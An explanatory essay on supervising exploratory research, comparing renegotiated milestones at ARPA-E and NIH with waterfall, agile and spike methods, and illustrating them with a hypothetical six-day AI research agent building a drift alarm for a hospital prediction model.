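# Exploratory research tasks that resist advance definition of milestones

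## What makes a research task exploratory

In an exploratory task, the worker discovers the route, and often the exact question, only by doing the work. Much scientific research is exploratory, and so is the design of new kinds of product. For example, a chemist screening compounds against a disease cannot plan the second screen until the first has produced results. Even when done well, exploratory work normally includes dead ends, which are lines of work that would not succeed however long anyone continued them, and pivots, which are deliberate changes of approach or question in response to a finding.

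*Managing exploratory projects* (2019) describes traditional project management as working from known means towards known goals. Its simplest textbook version has five stages: initiation, planning, execution, monitoring and closure. In *The special nature of research projects*, Mewburn, Thomson and colleagues (2026) point out that university forms and grant systems are still based on those stages, although project-management scholars have long thought them outdated. One of Mewburn's own projects began as an idea for a single paper about academic job advertisements and grew over a decade into six research projects and two commercial ventures. It had no name for the first couple of years. By contrast, Grant, a co-author who works in health research, has experience of studies that stay close to the original timetable, some with "stop go criteria" under which a funder can withdraw its money early.

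Researchers have to plan their work even when its outcome is uncertain. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the guide that statisticians use to decide what counts as research and development, lists five criteria that an activity must meet. One is uncertainty, meaning that at the outset nobody can determine precisely the kind of outcome, the cost or the time. Another is that someone has planned and budgeted the work and keeps records of it. A project still qualifies if it rules out some hypotheses but not others, or if its main hypothesis fails. With this much uncertainty, it is hard to know what would be useful to write in the plan.

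### Three kinds of task

Turner and Cochrane (1993), in *Goals-and-methods matrix*, classified projects by whether the goal is well defined and whether the methods of reaching it are. Three of the combinations matter most here. (The remaining one, a familiar method with an unclear goal, makes the same trouble for milestones as a goal that moves.)

An engineer porting a program from one programming language to another knows the goal and the steps in advance. The new version must behave like the old one, which the engineer can check with the old version's tests. The engineer can also list the modules at the start and tick them off as they are ported. Estimates may be badly wrong, but a surprise in one module rarely changes what later modules need to do.

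Mathematicians trying to prove a stated theorem agree beforehand on what would count as success, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. But they do not know in advance which lemmas, or intermediate statements, will lead to a proof. Someone may prove three lemmas correctly and then discover that the argument they were meant to support fails.

When people try to explain a phenomenon or design a new kind of product, their goal shifts as they work. For *Exploration and Project Management* (2008), Lenfle followed a European carmaker for three years as it developed "telematics", services such as emergency calls and traffic information that reach the driver through the car. The team of about twenty people had two different ideas of what it was making. One was that telematics was another piece of onboard equipment, like the airbag, so speed to market mattered and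 the income would come from selling equipment. The other was that it was a way of staying in touch with customers, so the company needed more time and would profit indirectly through loyalty. Lenfle argues that the company could not have settled its strategy before starting work, because the work supplied the knowledge needed to choose. The company eventually gave up on in-car "infotainment" and concentrated on services closer to driving. Lenfle writes that in projects of this sort, the search for an answer may produce knowledge that undermines the original question.

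Some scholars keep the word "exploratory" for this last case. *Disentangling Exploitation and Exploration* (2019) quotes a later definition by Lenfle, in which neither the goals nor the means are clear at the start. The wider sense, which includes trying to prove a theorem, is more useful for thinking about supervision, because an unknown route is enough to spoil most intermediate milestones. The boundary between the two senses also isn't sharp, since a supposed theorem can turn out to be false, and then the prover's goal changes too.

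### What a milestone needs

A milestone is a result named before the work starts, with a test of whether it has been reached and normally a date. The US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke funds treatments for exposure to dangerous chemicals. Its guide for applicants, *CounterACT Cooperative Agreements Examples*, calls for a goal with a timeline, criteria for success and a short rationale, and warns that a list of tasks is not a list of milestones. Finding no adverse events at five times the therapeutic dose qualifies as a milestone, but completing a toxicology study does not, since the study may show that the molecule is unfit for human use. In one of the institute's invented examples, a cyanide antidote must halve deaths among mice when injected twenty minutes after exposure, which anyone with the data can check.

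NIH's *Milestone Driven Awards* describes grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the parent body of NINDS, whose funding ends if researchers miss the first-phase milestone. A milestone is called a go/no-go criterion when missing it is meant to end the project.

NINDS restricts this programme to product-oriented research with clear deliverables, however, and the restriction matters. Outside it, parts of the milestone start to fail.

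| Task | Named result | Test | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porting a program | Holds: the modules are known | Holds: the old program's tests | Holds, with some slippage |
| Proving a stated theorem | Holds for the theorem, fails for the lemmas on the way | Holds: a proof is valid or it is not | Fails |
| Explaining a phenomenon or designing a new kind of product | Fails: the result may change its identity | Fails with the name | Fails |

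The only date a manager can set for the theorem is a date to stop work on it. This is called a time box, a fixed amount of time or money after which work stops for review, whatever the worker has achieved. It limits the loss without predicting that the work will produce anything by then.

### The two jobs of a checkpoint review

A checkpoint review is a pause in which someone other than the worker examines the work so far and decides how it should continue. It does not require a milestone. A phase gate is a checkpoint review that a project must pass to move from one fixed stage of a plan to the next.

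Such a review has two jobs, to establish whether the work so far is sound and to decide whether to continue, change direction or stop. NASA gives these jobs to different people. NASA (2013) describes "key decision points" at which, after one or more reviews, a named official called the Decision Authority decides whether a project may enter its next phase. Under NASA's *Independent Review Process*, a standing board reports findings and recommendations, which pass through management councils before that official decides. Stage-Gate, a commercial process for product development, combines the jobs in a single gate, where gatekeepers assess the quality of execution and the business case and return a verdict of go, kill, hold or recycle.

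A single verdict can hide whether a review is judging the opportunity or the team's work. The AIM Institute's *Do your Stage-Gate® reviews separate Execution Quality & Opportunity Quality?* describes two hypothetical teams whose reviews both end in a no-go. The first team interviewed customers carefully, found that they had no important unmet need, and recommended halting its own project. The second team met only a few customers and did it poorly. Managers can trust the first team's finding, but they still know almost nothing about the second team's product, so killing it would be a guess.

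McGowan, who managed exploratory aircraft research at NASA's Langley Research Center, made a similar distinction. In *Managing Exploratory Research Projects*, McGowan writes that establishing that a technology does not work can count as success. The failures McGowan lists are failures of conduct, such as neglecting the best available science or making a poor effort. Separate reviews, usually held twice a year, cover how close the team is and whether it should stay on its path. McGowan concedes that these reviews are usually subjective.

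A review can lead to a false stop, which ends a line of work that would have succeeded, or a false continuation, which lets a dead end run on. Checking that the experiments were sound helps prevent both errors, since a badly designed experiment can make a good idea look like a dead end, or the reverse. But even a well-run experiment may show only that one version of an idea failed. Some supervisors therefore impose a commitment period, during which the worker may not change direction without permission.

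### Why long agent tasks raise the question

A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and writes up experiments over many steps with little or no human help. When an agent works for ten minutes, a person can read the result and judge it. After several days, the agent has produced a paper, code, a long log and a chain of choices that each depended on the one before, and a person needs correspondingly longer to check it all. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had experts grade papers that agents had written. Proper grading required specialists in the exact question and took days of their time, so the study covered only two research questions.

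The natural remedy is to check smaller pieces earlier, which is easy when there is something definite to check. Kirgis and colleagues contrast their open questions with benchmarks such as PostTrainBench, in which an agent trains small language models for a fixed time and a program scores the result on a set of questions. Such scoring is objective and easy to repeat, but it works only where someone can reduce success to a metric beforehand. Halfway through an open question, the reviewer has an unfinished argument to read instead of a score. Judging it may take most of the effort of judging the finished paper, and the reviewer must repeat that effort at the next checkpoint.

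### An agent with six days

A task from Kirgis and colleagues illustrates the problem. Suppose a hospital uses a prior-fitted network, a model that takes in a table of past patients with known outcomes and new patients without them, then predicts the missing outcomes in a single pass. The model is trained on the assumption that old and new rows come from the same source. If the hospital starts admitting a different sort of patient, the predictions may get worse without warning, and the true outcomes that would reveal the errors arrive late or never.

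An agent has six days, $3,000 for its own model use and a separate allowance of computing power to build an alarm. The alarm must go off when accuracy on the new rows has dropped enough to matter and stay quiet when the data have changed harmlessly, such as when someone rescales a column. The agent can choose its own approach and may inspect the model's internal signals, but its method must exploit something particular to this type of model. The agent must also explain why the method works, test it and write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

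On day zero a manager might begin from a plausible first idea. A prior-fitted network uses "attention", a set of weights that govern how much each past patient contributes to a prediction. Perhaps those weights spread out thinly when a new patient resembles nobody in the table. The manager's list, with invented figures, could look like this:

| Day | Milestone | If the attention idea fails on day 2 |
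|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twenty data sets in hand, ten with a harmful change and ten with a harmless one | Still useful |
| 2 | Attention spreads out in at least eight of the harmful cases and at most two of the harmless ones | Missed |
| 3 | An alarm threshold that gives false alarms on at most 5% of harmless batches | Meaningless: there is no signal to put a threshold on |
| 4 | A mathematical argument that attention must spread when accuracy falls | Meaningless: there is no such effect to explain |
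| 5 | The attention alarm beats two published detectors on real data | Meaningless: there is no alarm to compare |
| 6 | Paper complete | Reachable, but uninformative |

The day-2 item is a good milestone because a reviewer can check whether the twenty data sets gave the idea a fair test, then decide whether the agent should try attention in another form or move on to a different signal. The next three items assume that the idea will work, so they have to be dropped if it fails. The last item still applies, but only because it records the completion of a paper, and an agent can complete a paper about almost anything. NINDS rejects milestones of this kind.

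The manager could not have avoided this by leaving attention out. The milestone "Some internal signal separates harmful from harmless changes" can be stated and tested, but reaching it is most of the task, and nobody has grounds for scheduling it for day 2 or any other day. Rewriting the list around a second signal only postpones the problem until that signal fails.

The goal can shift as well. Suppose the hospital's patients stay the same but the relation between their records and their outcomes changes, perhaps because of a new treatment that the records do not show. The model's accuracy falls. Without their outcomes, the new rows look the same as before, so no alarm that relies on them can detect the fall, even by reading the model's internals. An agent that works this out on day 3 can ask a better question than the one it started with, namely which losses of accuracy such an alarm can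 catch at all. Answering that question might be the agent's most valuable work of the week, but it is not on the manager's list.

### Four answers

Four groups have proposed ways of supervising work like this, mostly for human workers. Research funders agree on milestones at the start and renegotiate them when findings require it. For example, the US defence research agency DARPA assesses proposed programmes with the eight questions of the *Heilmeier Catechism*, the last of which is about the mid-term and final "exams". Agile software engineers give up fixed phases and have the worker show something usable at short intervals, then plan the next stretch from there. Innovation scholars prefer learning milestones, which a team meets by testing a named assumption, whatever the result. Economists who study incentives for discovery argue for leaving researchers alone for long stretches, because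 people who expect an early verdict tend to choose safe ideas.

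## The case for milestones agreed at the start and then renegotiated

George Heilmeier ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. The eight questions named after him start with what the researchers are trying to do, in plain language. The next six cover how people do it now and where that falls short, what is new about the approach, who would care if it worked, the risks, the cost and the time. The last is about the mid-term and final exams, so proposers must describe them before DARPA commits any money.

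Funders who work this way believe that they can't manage a project, or stop it fairly, without such exams. The two sides can agree at the start on what would count as failure, because nobody yet knows how the work will turn out. A year later the researchers have jobs and reputations tied to the project, and they can usually find a way to describe a disappointing result as promising. An official who dislikes the project can do the reverse. Congress wanted this discipline when it created ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, on DARPA's model in 2007. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) recounts that legislators expected the agency's director to set milestones, start projects quickly, and end or restructure them just as quickly if they missed their milestones.

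An economic argument also supports milestones. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) treats a research manager as holding options to delay a project, abandon it, shrink it, expand it or switch it to something else. The more uncertain the payoff, the more a manager should do to keep those options open, so on this view uncertainty is the reason to have milestones.

Suppose a funder backs ten projects at $3 million each (the figures are invented). If a test after the first $1 million correctly identifies six dead ends, the funder saves $12 million, enough for four more projects. But if the test also fails the one project that would have succeeded, the funder loses the only result worth having. The argument therefore depends on how well the test distinguishes dead ends from projects that would succeed.

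ARPA-E takes more risk at the start than a conventional funder. Two consultants found, in an analysis for the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, that 49% of the projects the agency funded would not have been chosen if it had ranked proposals by reviewers' scores alone. Among proposals with the same average score, the agency favoured those that reviewers disagreed about. Azoulay and colleagues argue that stopping weak projects early offsets the extra risk of choosing this way.

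### Phased awards at NIH

Phased awards are two-part NIH grants that end if researchers miss the first-phase milestone. NIH's *Innovation Grants to Nurture Initial Translational Efforts (IGNITE)* (2024) is a call for teams that already have a candidate drug for a neurological disorder. The teams first characterise the drug, measure how much of it reaches the right tissue and prepare an animal test, and only then find out whether it works in animals. The project may last three years and have $750,000 in direct costs.

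NIH puts go/no-go criteria between the two parts of an award so that the second half of the money isn't wasted on testing a drug that never reaches the brain. One milestone it suggests is keeping the drug at a specified level in an animal's brain for a specified time. If an application has no quantitative milestones, NIH withdraws it before reviewers see it. Staff may discuss changes to the milestones with the applicants before making the award, and the final set goes into the award notice.

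Drug developers know roughly what a drug has to do, which makes these milestones fairly easy to write. IGNITE excludes studies of how a disease works. But NIH's *Exploratory Clinical Neuroscience Research on Substance Use Disorders (R61/R33 Clinical Trial Optional)*, a call that opened in October 2026, applies the same format to research on the brain mechanisms of addiction. Applicants don't need preliminary data. They propose one or more critical experiments to test their idea and can receive up to two years and $500,000 in direct costs to run them. They can then receive up to three more years of funding.

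NIH still expects numbers here. It suggests that applicants consider the size of an effect, such as the percentage of variance it explains, or whether several measures agree. But it accepts that plans for the later years will be "somewhat speculative", and that their milestones may change in response to the early work. Award winners negotiate a list of milestones for each year with NIH staff. The agency directs projects that don't need two phases to its ordinary grants.

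This flexibility matters because a team can test its idea properly and still miss its milestone. If researchers look for a link between a brain signal and relapse and find none, they have learned something but have no effect size to report. NIH can then revise the milestone or stop the grant. ARPA-E makes the same choice every three months, and its records show how often it has chosen each option.

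### How ARPA-E runs a project

Most ARPA-E projects belong to a programme with a technical target. For example, a storage programme that began in 2010 funded only ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. The agency's larger projects typically last three years and cost between $2 million and $10 million. Each has a programme director, a scientist or engineer who joins the agency for three years and may oversee about twenty projects.

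After selecting a project, the agency spends about 90 days negotiating milestones with the team. They start from the result they hope to deliver and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. The critical go/no-go milestones typically begin early in the second year. According to the National Academies, teams tend to propose milestones they are confident of reaching, while the agency pushes them "to the edge, but not over".

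A hypothetical storage project aims to build a $100 battery by month 36. Working backwards, the team needs a full-size cell by month 27 and, by month 15, a cheap membrane that survives 1,000 charging cycles. The membrane is the go/no-go criterion because the team cannot reach the cost target without it.

Every quarter the team reports its progress and meets the programme director, who rates the project on technical results, cost, schedule and overall status. A green project is on track, a yellow one has missed milestones but can recover, and a red one has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover.

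Suppose that the membrane fails after 600 cycles. The director tries to find out why before deciding what to do:

- If 1,000 cycles was too ambitious, the director can lower the target.
- If the work is sound but slow, the director can move the date.
- If the team has no prospect of reaching the target during the project, the director can delete the milestone and write another.
- If the battery has no future without the membrane, the director can recommend ending the project.

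When a team meets a milestone easily, directors may also make later ones harder or set earlier dates for them. A struggling team may hear from the agency every week, partly so that neither side is surprised at the next review.

Milestones can be renegotiated only if a clear path to the final objective remains. After a go/no-go review, the agency may let the project continue, redirect it, put it on hold until more data arrive, suspend it, or end it. Its agreements with teams also allow it to intervene at any other time. But it sets aside a project's full budget at the start, so a team that keeps meeting its milestones need not worry about next year's appropriation from Congress.

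### What the records show

ARPA-E rarely terminated projects outright. Of 440 completed projects, it ended 25 early, or about 6%. The true share may be higher, because the National Academies elsewhere count only 234 of the 471 projects started as completed by the end of 2015. If the 440 include projects still running, and all 25 terminations are among the 234, the share is about 11%.

The agency changed milestones much more often. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17% had such changes in at least 25% of the quarters measured. These figures are undercounts because the agency's database recorded when staff created or deleted a milestone but had no separate entry for modifying one. If a director lowered the membrane target from 1,000 cycles to 800, or gave the team another six months, staff could update the existing milestone and the change would not be counted.

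The average project also gained $0.2 million and half a year. Azoulay and colleagues found that the agency was more likely to expand budgets and timelines than to cut them. Directors also give late projects extra time to reach their milestones, so an extension is not always a reward.

Directors rated 55% of project quarters green, 38% yellow and 7% red. Most projects (61%) never had a red quarter, while 9% were green from start to finish. The National Academies also published how ratings changed from one quarter to the next:

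| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

Ratings usually stayed the same, and a yellow project was more likely to improve than to get worse. Projects rarely went straight from green to red. The table and the overall shares together suggest that about five in six projects that turned red had been yellow the quarter before, so their directors had some warning.

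### What "two reds and out" would have ended

A stricter funder could end any project that received two red ratings in a row. According to the table, of every 100 projects that have just turned red, 34 get a better rating in the next quarter and 66 get a second red, so the funder would end those 66.

If past ratings do not affect a project's chance of improving, a project on its second red is as likely to improve as one on its first. On that assumption, 34% of the 66 projects the rule would have ended, or about 22, would have received a better rating the next quarter if they had continued. About 19 would have turned yellow and three green. Within a year, about 53 of the 66 would have left red at least once.

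The assumption is probably wrong. Some red projects are dead ends and others are slow starts, and the slow starts should tend to leave red sooner. If so, fewer than 66 projects would reach a second red, and those would have worse prospects than projects on their first red. The table also covers only projects that had a next quarter, so it leaves out the final reds of the terminated projects, all but three of which ended on red. This makes recovery look somewhat more common than it would if the agency had kept those projects going.

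A better rating also doesn't mean that a project succeeded. A yellow project is still missing milestones, and a red project's rating may improve because its director has deleted the milestone it missed. The 22 projects are therefore possible false stops, and the table cannot show how many would have produced anything useful.

Even so, the rule would have ended far more projects than the 25 that the agency actually ended. If 39% of the 440 projects, or about 172, had at least one red quarter, and two-thirds of those had a second, the rule would have ended roughly 113. With the smaller count of 234 projects, the figure is about 60. Both estimates are rough, partly because some projects first turned red in their last quarter and had no time for a second.

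The National Academies considered a rule of this kind and raised a different objection, that a project could get two red ratings for reasons unrelated to the technology. Its lead researcher might fall ill, for example, or have a family emergency. Some projects had consecutive red quarters, then improved and ran to full term. A fixed rule would treat all these cases alike, even though a programme director can tell them apart.

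### Whether directors cut the right projects

In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used ARPA-E's internal data to study how staff changed projects after funding them. Staff made changes often, especially to timelines, and more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. This fits the funders' argument that reviews are valuable mainly because they limit losses.

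Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects whose timeline or budget was cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. Small size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. Directors may have correctly identified the weak projects. But a team that plans for three years and then loses one may also produce less than a team that planned for two all along, even if its idea was just as good. The finding fits both explanations, and short-term outputs are a poor guide to the rare breakthroughs that ARPA-E exists to fund.

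Goldstein and Kearney conclude that this style of management, combined with a high tolerance for risk at the start, can make public research funding more productive. Their evidence overlaps heavily with that of the National Academies, since they were the consultants who analysed the agency's data for that assessment. Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the committee that wrote the assessment, so the three publications should not count as independent confirmations.

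None of this evidence compares ARPA-E's projects with similar projects that were not managed this way. The National Academies thought such a control group would be extremely difficult to create for a government programme. The National Academies also had no systematic record of why staff changed each milestone. Milestone changes were correlated with ratings, but without those reasons nobody can tell which led to the other.

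### A target rewritten after the result

A milestone that someone rewrites after seeing the result is a weak test because everyone already knows whether the project will meet it. If a battery membrane lasts 600 cycles and the director then lowers the target to 600, the project's status can go from red to green with no change in the battery.

If the director instead sets a target of 900 cycles for a new membrane that the team has yet to make, this milestone can be as good a test as the original, because nobody knows whether the team will succeed. Renegotiation does the most damage when it applies to work the team has already finished.

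A project can drift even when each revised milestone is a fair test. The team might meet every revised target while the projected cost of its battery gradually rises from $100 to $300 per kilowatt-hour. ARPA-E's requirement of a clear path to the final objective should prevent this, but somebody has to judge whether the path is still clear. Drift would be easier to see if the old targets were kept next to the new ones, with the reason for each change, but ARPA-E's database did not reliably keep the old targets.

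The programme director's several roles make the problem worse. An ARPA-E programme director negotiates the milestones, rates the project against them, changes them and recommends whether to end it, although the head of the agency makes the final decision on termination. A director who has championed a project has some reason to be lenient. NASA, by contrast, has some people examine the work and others decide its future.

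There is a little evidence against the worry that directors go easy on their own projects. Because directors serve short terms, 70% of projects changed directors at least once, and a successor has less reason to protect a predecessor's choices. If directors were routinely lenient, projects that changed directors might have more terminations or red final ratings. The consultants found no such relationship after allowing for the type of organisation and the project's initial budget and length. This evidence is only indirect, since a new director may inherit the old one's lenient milestones.

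The agency's better defence is that its staff use milestones for more than passing or failing a team. Teams and technical staff told the National Academies that quarterly meetings were about what the team had learned. A team that reaches 600 cycles and can show which chemical broke down may be in a better position than one that reaches 1,000 and cannot explain why. The original target is still useful in these meetings because the team has to explain the gap between what it expected and what it found. Without a written target, the team could more easily claim it had expected 600 cycles all along.

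This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the original case for milestones. Funders wanted a test agreed in advance so that a decision to stop would not depend on one official's opinion. If the official can excuse a miss whenever the team has learned enough, the decision depends on that opinion again. A team then cannot know in advance whether missing its target will lead to six more months or a termination notice.

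The method also needs reviewers who know the field well enough to judge an explanation. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that one might expect taking control away from researchers to hinder exploration, as the economist Manso's theory implies. They answer that programme directors do much of the exploring at ARPA-E. The directors choose the goals and the projects and must themselves tolerate failure, so hiring good ones is essential.

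### Which projects suit this approach

Even supporters of the ARPA model limit it to research with measurable goals and sub-goals. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that it would suit the BRAIN Initiative, an NIH effort to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, because there is no practical way to measure that understanding. They also exclude most basic research, where sub-goals are often hard to define. NIH is more optimistic in its funding call on addiction, which requires quantitative milestones for work on brain mechanisms, but only in the first phase, and allows them to be revised.

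DARPA has not always relied on go/no-go reviews. It emphasised them under Heilmeier and again under Tony Tether (director from 2001 to 2008). In the 1960s and 1990s it was better known for broad calls for proposals and for backing good people, although it required quarterly progress reports throughout. DARPA's most famous success, the ARPANET, which was the forerunner of the internet, dates from the 1960s, so it is not good evidence for strict milestones.

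Renegotiation works well when the method changes but the goal doesn't. In the six-day task of building an alarm for a hospital's prediction model, when the attention idea fails on day 2, the manager could replace the next three milestones with new ones for a different signal. The final test, whether the alarm beats two published detectors, would still make sense.

The agent's discovery on day 3, that no such alarm can catch certain losses of accuracy, is harder to handle. It leaves no clear path to the alarm the manager asked for, so under a strict reading of ARPA-E's condition, renegotiation would end there. The manager could redirect the project towards the agent's new question, but the original milestones would not help the manager decide whether that question was worth the remaining three days.

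## The agile case against fixed phases

Renegotiating milestones lets a funder change how a project pursues its goal, but the goal itself must stay fixed. Software engineers often lack a fixed goal, because customers find out what they want from a program partly by using it. The engineers who developed "agile" methods therefore objected to the traditional order of work, in which a team decides what to build, then how to build it, and only then starts building.

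### The phase-by-phase plan

Royce, an engineer who had spent years on software for spacecraft missions, drew the best-known diagram of a fixed-phase plan in *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970). It shows a large program passing through seven steps: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing and operations. Engineers now call this a "waterfall" because the work runs downhill from each step to the next. A manager can put a phase gate after every step and check one finished document before the team moves on.

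Royce saw the appeal of this order. If a problem in one step forces changes only to the step before, most of the earlier work survives and the team always has a firm version to fall back on. But testing comes near the end, and until then the team can only estimate how fast the program will run and how much memory it will need. If the finished program is too slow, a small patch won't fix it, so the team has to redesign the program or relax the requirements. Royce expected such a project to overrun its schedule or budget by up to 100%.

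Royce wrote that this way of working "is risky and invites failure", yet also called the approach "fundamentally sound". Leanpub's *Who's Afraid of The Big Bad Waterfall?* reconciles the two statements by applying the warning only to a plan with no feedback between steps. That reading understates the plan's risk, because the failure Royce described begins in testing and reaches back to the requirements, so feedback between neighbouring steps would not contain it.

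Royce proposed five additions to make the plan safer, one of which was to build anything truly new twice. A team might spend the first ten months of a 30-month project taking a small pilot version through every step, so that the manager can test "some key hypotheses" instead of relying on people's judgement, which Royce thought was invariably too optimistic. Even this defence of phases includes an exploratory pass, although it assumes that one will be enough.

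Royce also added a great deal of documentation. Royce had met programmers who were "90-percent finished" month after month, and wanted written designs as tangible evidence of completed work. When Royce reviewed a project whose documents were in a very bad state, Royce advised replacing its managers and stopping all other work until the documents had caught up.

### Why no design follows the plan

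Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process* (1986), argued that nobody has ever designed software in a perfectly rational way and that probably nobody ever will. In a rational process, as they used the term, designers would derive a program from its requirements much as a mathematician derives a theorem from axioms, with a good reason for every step. They listed seven obstacles. All of them could arise in the six-day task of building an alarm for a hospital's prediction model, as these invented examples show:

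| Obstacle | How it might arise in the alarm task |
|---|---|
| Clients don't know exactly what they want | The manager wants an alarm when accuracy drops "enough to matter", but has not decided how much that is |
| Designers learn many details only while building, and some of these invalidate the design | The attention idea fails on day 2 |
| There are too many details for anyone to take in | The agent overlooks how one data set records missing values |
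| Circumstances outside the project change | The hospital switches to a newer version of the model |
| People make mistakes | A bug mislabels some harmless changes as harmful |
| Designers arrive with favourite ideas | The manager started with attention because it sounded plausible |
| Designers reuse software built for something else | The agent adapts a detector written for another type of model |

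Better planning would ease several of these problems. The manager could decide what size of drop matters, and a second person could catch the bug. But planning can't give designers the facts they can learn only by building. Parnas and Clements write that designers must backtrack when those facts invalidate the design.

Backtracking also affects the final design, because designers try to save as much finished work as they can. The result may be a design that nobody would have chosen from scratch. For example, an agent that has spent two days writing code to measure attention may next study a signal that the same code can measure, even if a different signal is more promising.

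### A clean account written afterwards

Parnas and Clements advised designers to fake the ideal process rather than give up on it, by producing the documents they would have produced if they had worked in the ideal order. The designers begin with the requirements, then divide the program into modules, specify how the modules connect, and so on. If they don't yet know something, they note the gap where the information belongs and carry on, expecting that part to change. When they find an error, they correct it and every later document it affects. The finished documents describe a sensible route from the requirements to the program, although the designers did not follow it.

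This effort partly benefits supervisors. Parnas and Clements define each stage by its product, and specify what criteria the product must satisfy, who should make it and what information they should use. Without defined products, they write, only "mind-readers" could manage the work, because nobody else could tell what was due or whether it was good enough. They also consider regular review by outsiders essential.

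Nobody can write down the right sequence of steps for exploratory work in advance, but a worker who follows Parnas and Clements's advice can write a clean sequence afterwards, and a reviewer can check each step. Parnas and Clements point out that mathematicians do this all the time. A first proof is often tortuous, and mathematicians publish a simpler one because readers care about whether the theorem is true, not how somebody discovered it. Lemmas can be good steps in the published proof even if they would have made poor milestones.

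A reviewer can also start before the work is finished, because the designers keep the documents up to date as they go. On day 3, the hospital agent could hand over a partial paper with the explanation of why the method works marked as missing. The reviewer could still check how the agent defined a harmful change and whether the test data were suitable.

The comparison with proofs does not hold for experiments, however. A proof is valid no matter how many failed attempts came before it. Suppose an agent tests 20 useless signals, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one will pass is about 64%, and a paper that reported only that signal could look convincing. Readers would need to know about the other 19 to judge the result.

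Parnas and Clements departed from their own ideal by recording every design alternative they had considered and rejected, with the reasons. A reviewer of experiments needs a similar record of everything the worker tried, preferably made at the time, because a worker who compiles it at the end may forget the failures or leave them out.

The two engineers offer one example to show that the extra work is worthwhile. Parnas and others wrote a requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a US Navy aircraft, to demonstrate the method. Years later, testers were still using it to choose their tests, and engineers consulted it when they planned changes. The document therefore helped people maintain the software, but that is weak evidence that reviewing such documents helps anyone spot a dead end early.

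### Working software as the measure of progress

Agile developers kept frequent reviews but changed what a team should show at each one. According to Microsoft's *Agile Values, Principles, and Practices*, a group of them published a manifesto in 2001 that placed working software above comprehensive documentation, and responding to change above following a plan. In the principles behind the Agile Manifesto, they asked teams to deliver working software at intervals of a couple of weeks to a couple of months, the shorter the better. They made working software "the primary measure of progress" and welcomed new requirements even late in a project.

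*Adapting Scrum to Managing a Research Group* (Hicks and Foster, 2010) describes Scrum, a popular agile method in which teams of about seven people work in "sprints" of four to six weeks. Each sprint ends with a working prototype, after which the team and its managers spend up to a day planning the next one. During a sprint, the team meets for 15 minutes every day, and each member says what they have done since the last meeting, whether anything is in their way and what they will do next.

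A hospital that wants an online booking system might, after the first sprint, have a page that books appointments for a single clinic. Receptionists try it and discover that parents often want to book two children at once, which nobody had mentioned. Under a phase-by-phase plan, they might not have discovered this until the whole system was ready for testing. The receptionists can also see how far the work has got by using the page, so they don't need to rely on the programmers' account.

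Short cycles catch only the mistakes that show up in an early version. The booking page might work perfectly for one clinic and fail when forty clinics use it together, the kind of problem Royce worried about. But with short cycles, a team that is building the wrong thing can find out after much less work.

### Investigations that produce an answer

Agile teams make an exception to the rule that work should produce something usable. In Extreme Programming, another agile method, a "spike" is a short technical investigation that produces an answer rather than a feature. *Create a Spike Solution* (Wells, 1999) describes it as a very simple program that addresses only one problem. When a technical difficulty threatens to hold up a project, Wells suggests putting two developers on it for a week or two and expecting to throw the code away.

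Most spikes are smaller than that. Shore and Warden (2021) put the usual length at less than a day. The example in *Spike Solutions* (Shore and Warden, 2010) takes ten minutes. A programmer wants to know whether Java raises an error when a whole number becomes too large for it, so the programmer adds one to the largest number allowed. Java raises no error, and the result wraps round to about minus two billion. The programmer now knows what to guard against and can delete the code.

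A spike can succeed by showing that a plan won't work. One of Shore and Warden's customers asked for a feature, and a spike revealed that an internet standard prohibited the way it was supposed to work. They found another design. If the team had treated the feature itself as a milestone, the discovery would have counted as a failure.

An O'Reilly guide recommends that teams give a spike a time box instead of an estimate, since nobody knows how long it will take to find an answer. When the time is up, they check whether they have answered the question. Microsoft's *Technical Spike* adds that the people who run a spike should find facts and leave the wider team to decide what to do. NASA likewise separates examining work from deciding its future.

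The day-2 milestone in the hospital task would make a good spike. The agent would spend a day or two testing whether attention spreads out when accuracy falls, then report the result either way. The team would face a harder decision if the time box ended without a clear answer, for example if attention spread out in six of the ten harmful cases and three of the ten harmless ones. It would then have to choose between spending more time on the question and trying something else, and there is no rule in a spike for making that choice.

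Software teams use spikes to prepare for ordinary work, but an exploratory project may consist almost entirely of spikes. Deciding which question to ask next then becomes a large part of the job. Some other methods have a rule for this. For example, teams using Boehm's spiral model tackle the biggest risks first, and those using lean startup test the assumptions on which a business depends.

### Problems that people understand by trying to solve them

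A spike needs a clear question, and in design work people may not have one until they have tried some answers. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, made this argument about social policy, whose problems they called "wicked", meaning tricky or malignant. Someone who wants to reduce poverty must decide whether it comes from a weak economy, a lack of skills, poor health or something else. Each diagnosis points towards a remedy, such as better schools or clinics, and determines what information the planner should collect. Rittel and Webber concluded that a planner cannot "first understand, then solve", so a plan divided into those phases will not work.

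They also argued that wicked problems have no stopping rule. A chess player knows when a puzzle is solved, but a planner can always look for a better policy and stops only when time, money or patience runs out. A time box at least sets a time limit in advance.

Their argument applies only partly to research. Rittel and Webber thought that scientists mostly work on "tame" problems, such as identifying an unknown chemical compound. They also denied that planners can learn by trial and error, since nobody can build a freeway to see how it works and then easily undo it. This would be a serious objection to using agile methods for social policy, but a researcher can usually recover from a failed experiment. Exploratory research is therefore like a wicked problem in that fixed phases don't suit it, but short cycles of trial and error are usually safe.

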